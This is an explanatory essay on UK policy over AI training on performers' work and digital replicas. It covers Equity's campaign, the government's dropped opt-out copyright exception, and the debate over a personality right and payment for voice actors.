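The Pact deal has no explicit protection against AI training, so Equity is asking the government for a law requiring performers' consent and payment. It also wants a personality right covering digital replicas. Parliament could grant either without the other, because the training law would apply to an AI system's training material and the personality right to its output.

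### The plan for a data mining exception

Developers normally have to copy works to train a model on them. In the UK, they need a licence from the rights holder to do this unless an exception applies. An exception introduced in 2014 covers text and data mining (using software to find patterns in large amounts of material), but only for non-commercial research, so a company building a voice product to sell cannot rely on it.

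In June 2022 the government proposed extending the exception to commercial uses, with no way for rights holders to opt out. That October, Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the EU's version, which allows commercial mining unless the rights holder objects, was "a good compromise". Fleming replied that a corporation or a large photojournalism firm could manage an opt-out, but an individual performer would find it difficult (*A creative future*, transcript of evidence, 2022).

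Ministers appeared to have dropped the plan by May 2023, when Fleming gave evidence to MPs. He thanked the minister Julia Lopez for meeting Equity about it. When an MP asked whether he was confident that the exception would not come back, he said "No", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

In December 2024, a Labour government revived the proposed copyright exception for AI training, this time with an opt-out. A consultation that ran until 25 February 2025 offered four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception, or create an exception with an opt-out and transparency rules. The government preferred the last option, which would have let developers copy any work for commercial training unless the rights holder had reserved its rights, typically with a signal that software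 can read.

The main practical objection in the British Equity Collecting Society's *Response to Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was that actors do not control the websites that carry their work. If a broadcaster put an opt-out signal on its streaming site, a developer's software would have to skip the dramas there, but it could still find a scene that a fan had uploaded elsewhere. The society, which is separate from Equity, pointed out that one common signal, a file called robots.txt, applies to a whole website rather than a particular film. Opting out might also remove a work from search results.

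According to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*, developers said that they struggled to get enough data to train large models in Britain and that copyright could hold back products built on top of those models. Other countries, including the United States and Japan, allow or arguably allow some training on public material without individual licences, so a company that finds British rules too strict can train elsewhere. Outside the industry, Keller (2025) called the EU's approach a "sensible balance" between rights holders' interests and others' in *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Open Future Foundation.

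The economic case for this exception was weak, because some respondents from the AI and research sectors thought the opt-out would still leave Britain stricter than its competitors. A company that could train abroad without honouring opt-outs would have little reason to move to Britain. Lees and Pavis (2025), in *Response to the Intellectual Property Office consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, also thought the option unlikely to meet its aims as drafted. They were writing for a network that includes both AI developers and people from the creative industries. However, the ease of training abroad also weakens Equity's position, since a British licensing rule gives little protection to actors whose recordings companies copy in other countries.

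### The government drops its preference

Equity's annual conference voted in May 2025 to campaign against the exception, the Morning Star reported in *Creatives need a ‘regime of personality rights’ to protect them against AI*. In September the union took a motion to the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, calling for political and campaign work to strengthen workers' rights in response to AI. Fleming argued in *This isn’t innovation, it’s exploitation* that the opt-out would "essentially legalise this theft". He repeated the demands for transparency, consent and payment from Equity's open letter that February.

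The motion probably did little to change the government's position, which had already begun to shift. Fleming himself wrote that ministers had responded to a backlash earlier in the year by saying they had no preferred option. Much of that backlash came from elsewhere. In May, about 400 people, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed a letter asking the prime minister to back a law that would make AI companies disclose the creative work they train on.

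On 18 March 2026 the UK Government confirmed that an exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred option. It had received 11,520 responses to the consultation, and most respondents rejected the option. Most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many followed template letters, so they show broad opposition within those industries but don't measure public opinion. The government also cited gaps in the evidence and rapid change in AI and in other countries' laws. Equity contributed to the pressure, but there is no way to tell how much difference it made.

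The government did not choose a replacement. It said it would gather more evidence, watch court cases and foreign rules, and work with industry on voluntary good practice for disclosing training material. It decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now. Performers avoided a change that would have weakened their position, but gained no new right to be told about AI training, refuse it or be paid for it.

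### Who would receive the money

Actors might not be paid even under a strict licensing rule. If an actor has transferred the rights in a performance to a film producer, an AI developer can license the film from the producer without asking the actor. BECS said producers have always made performers sign away any exclusive rights that can legally be transferred. It argued that transfers in Equity's existing agreements should not be read as covering AI training, but accepted that some producers might dispute this.

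As a fallback, BECS proposed that AI developers would owe performers a payment by law for as long as a model trained on their work remained in use. Performers could transfer this right to a collecting society but not to a producer. BECS has an interest in the idea because it would be an obvious candidate to handle the money. *Copyright and AI* (2025), from CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, similarly suggested that authors, artists and performers should receive a share of licensing revenue.

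Equity has been warier of payments set by statute. Fleming told the Lords in 2022 that its members earned significantly better royalties than performers in continental Europe because the union negotiated them. He wanted legislation mainly to push companies without a tradition of dealing with unions, such as games producers, into negotiating. That makes sense for companies that need to hire actors, but it is less convincing for those that train on old recordings and never hire actors, because Equity has no labour to withhold from them. For these companies, a payment that actors cannot sign away looks like the better option.

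### Equity's proposals on likeness

Fleming told the Lords that Laurence Olivier's *Hamlet* was "not protected, not really". This was an exaggeration, since performers' rights do cover copying a recording of a performance. Equity wanted the law to cover imitations too, and in 2022 it proposed several ways to do this.

One option was to amend the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Section 182, on recording live performances, would also cover using AI to synthesise a performance. Section 182A, on copying recordings, would also cover using them to synthesise a new performance. Alternatively, Parliament could add a separate right to control the reproduction of a performance. Any of these changes would fit easily into the existing law, but they would protect people only as performers, so they would not help a nurse whose face appeared in a fake advert.

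Equity also asked for image rights modelled on Guernsey's, where a person can register their "personnage", meaning the person or character behind an image. Registration creates a property right that the owner can license or sell, and Equity wanted the British right to continue after death. Most registrants in Guernsey had been image rights companies or people looking for new ways to protect their persona. A similar register in Britain might suit a film star with a lawyer better than a voice artist who has never thought of registering their voice.

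The union's other proposal was to implement the Beijing Treaty, a 2012 international agreement on audio-visual performances. Doing so would extend screen actors' moral rights beyond the sound of their performances. The UK government's *Impact Assessment on Beijing Treaty (Rights in Audiovisual Performances)*, however, gives priority to securing rights and income for British performers abroad. BECS believed the wider moral rights would help against AI look-alikes and sound-alikes, though they would still be a poor fit for a replica in an entirely new scene.

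Equity now puts most of its effort into a personality right. According to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), the right would cover appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Professional performers would have a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods. Everyone, performer or not, could object to unauthorised digital replicas and false attribution. The reported plan does not mention a register.

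### A consultation that missed the summer

In its March 2026 report the government agreed that AI impersonation created new risks for artists and the public, but it promised only to explore options, including whether a digital replica or personality right would help. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had held its own inquiry into AI and copyright, supported stronger protection the same month.

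The government planned to open a consultation on digital replicas in summer 2026. It had not done so by 13 October, when Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister Ian Murray to ask when it would begin. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), also asked which department was now responsible for AI and copyright, because a government reorganisation had left this unclear.

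Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy had promised the Labour Party conference on 30 September that she would tackle "abusive and non-consensual images". Equity responded the same day that a personality right would help, and on 30 November it published an open letter to her. Judi Dench, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman signed it, along with more than 5,000 Equity members, roughly a tenth of the union. *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026) put the total number of signatories at more than 6,000.

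The letter called for rights for "every one of us", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). Its claim that there were "no protections in place" is too strong, because it is already illegal in the UK to create or share fake intimate images of someone without permission, and data protection law and passing off cover some other cases. John Enser, a media lawyer at CMS, was more careful, saying in Inquisitr that performers have no *direct* protections against replicas. He thought that someone who made a deepfake from an actor's voice had probably infringed somebody's rights, though these might belong to a film studio rather than the actor.

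The consultation had not opened when the letter appeared, but the department said it would begin before the end of the year. The previous consultation ran for ten weeks, and the government then took almost 13 months to publish its conclusions. At the same pace, the government would report on digital replicas in spring 2028, and any new law would come later.

### Objections to a personality right

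The Motion Picture Association's concern about parody is serious, especially because Equity asks in its letter for the right to cover politicians. A prime minister who could block any unauthorised replica could block a satirical sketch that used one. BECS would allow exceptions for certain limited, "non-damaging" uses, but that would not be enough for satire, which is often meant to damage its target's reputation. An exception would work better if it depended on whether viewers would mistake the replica for the real person. A convincing fake of a minister announcing a bank closure would then be unlawful, while an obvious spoof of the same minister would be allowed.

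A right that covered mannerisms could also reach human impressionists. The chief executive of UK Music told MPs in 2023 that the singer Bette Midler had sued Ford after it hired a soundalike for an advert. Equity's plan is aimed at digital replicas, so Parliament could avoid this problem by explicitly excluding live impressions and ordinary acting from the right.

The government wants to protect "legitimate innovation", and a rule based on consent would leave many useful replicas unaffected because the performer agrees to them. Equity suggested in 2022 that AI could let actors appear in several productions at once and open up more work to deaf and disabled members. Such a rule is harder to apply to a historical documentary that recreates the voice of someone who died decades ago. The film-maker would need to know whether the right survives death, for how long, and who can give permission.

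Respondents to the consultation also disagreed about what form a right should take and who should have it. Equity would give professional performers a property right and everyone else a right to object. This would require a definition of "professional". A drama student or a popular streamer might have a voice worth licensing without belonging to any recognised profession. BECS would avoid the problem by letting everybody license their replica, whether or not their identity has commercial value.

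Performers may also sign away the new right, as they have with others. BECS would let people license their replicas but never transfer the right itself. However, a producer could get almost the same result from an exclusive licence covering every use forever, because the performer would still own the right but could do nothing with it. Equity's proposal to license only agreed uses and periods would address this well only if the law makes those limits compulsory. If a contract can override them, actors with little bargaining power will be asked to waive them before they get the job.

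BECS wanted courts to be able to order a replica's removal and award damages set by statute, partly so that protection would not depend on a claimant's wealth.

### A voice that sounds like nobody

Fleming told MPs in 2023 that computers were increasingly making radio adverts from "a mash-up of voices". His example was windscreen adverts, the kind of steady work that helps support actors while they do poorly paid theatre. A company could train a model on recordings of 1,000 actors and use it to generate such an advert in a new voice that sounds like none of them.

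A personality right would not help any of the 1,000 actors, because the advert does not imitate anyone's voice. Equity's proposed change to section 182A might help, since it refers to synthesising recordings and does not obviously require the result to be recognisable. But an actor would have to persuade a court that the advert synthesised her own recording, which was one of a thousand and cannot be heard in the result.

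A rule requiring consent for training fits the case much better. The company would have to ask each actor, or whoever held the rights, before copying the recordings. An actor who refused could keep her own voice out of the model, but she would still lose the windscreen advert to it, because the company could use another actor's recordings and the finished voice would sound much the same.

Payment might not make up for that loss either. If the company paid £200,000 a year for the recordings, split equally among the actors, each would get £200. Equity could try to negotiate a higher figure for all of them, and the company would find it harder to work around a refusal by hundreds of actors together than a refusal by one. This would depend on the company having to disclose whose recordings it used. BECS wants developers to identify each protected work in their training data, but the government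 has so far proposed only to develop good practice.

The company could also train the model abroad and sell the voice in Britain. BECS wants any model on the British market to comply with British law, wherever the developer trained it. The government has said it will keep monitoring developments and court decisions overseas.
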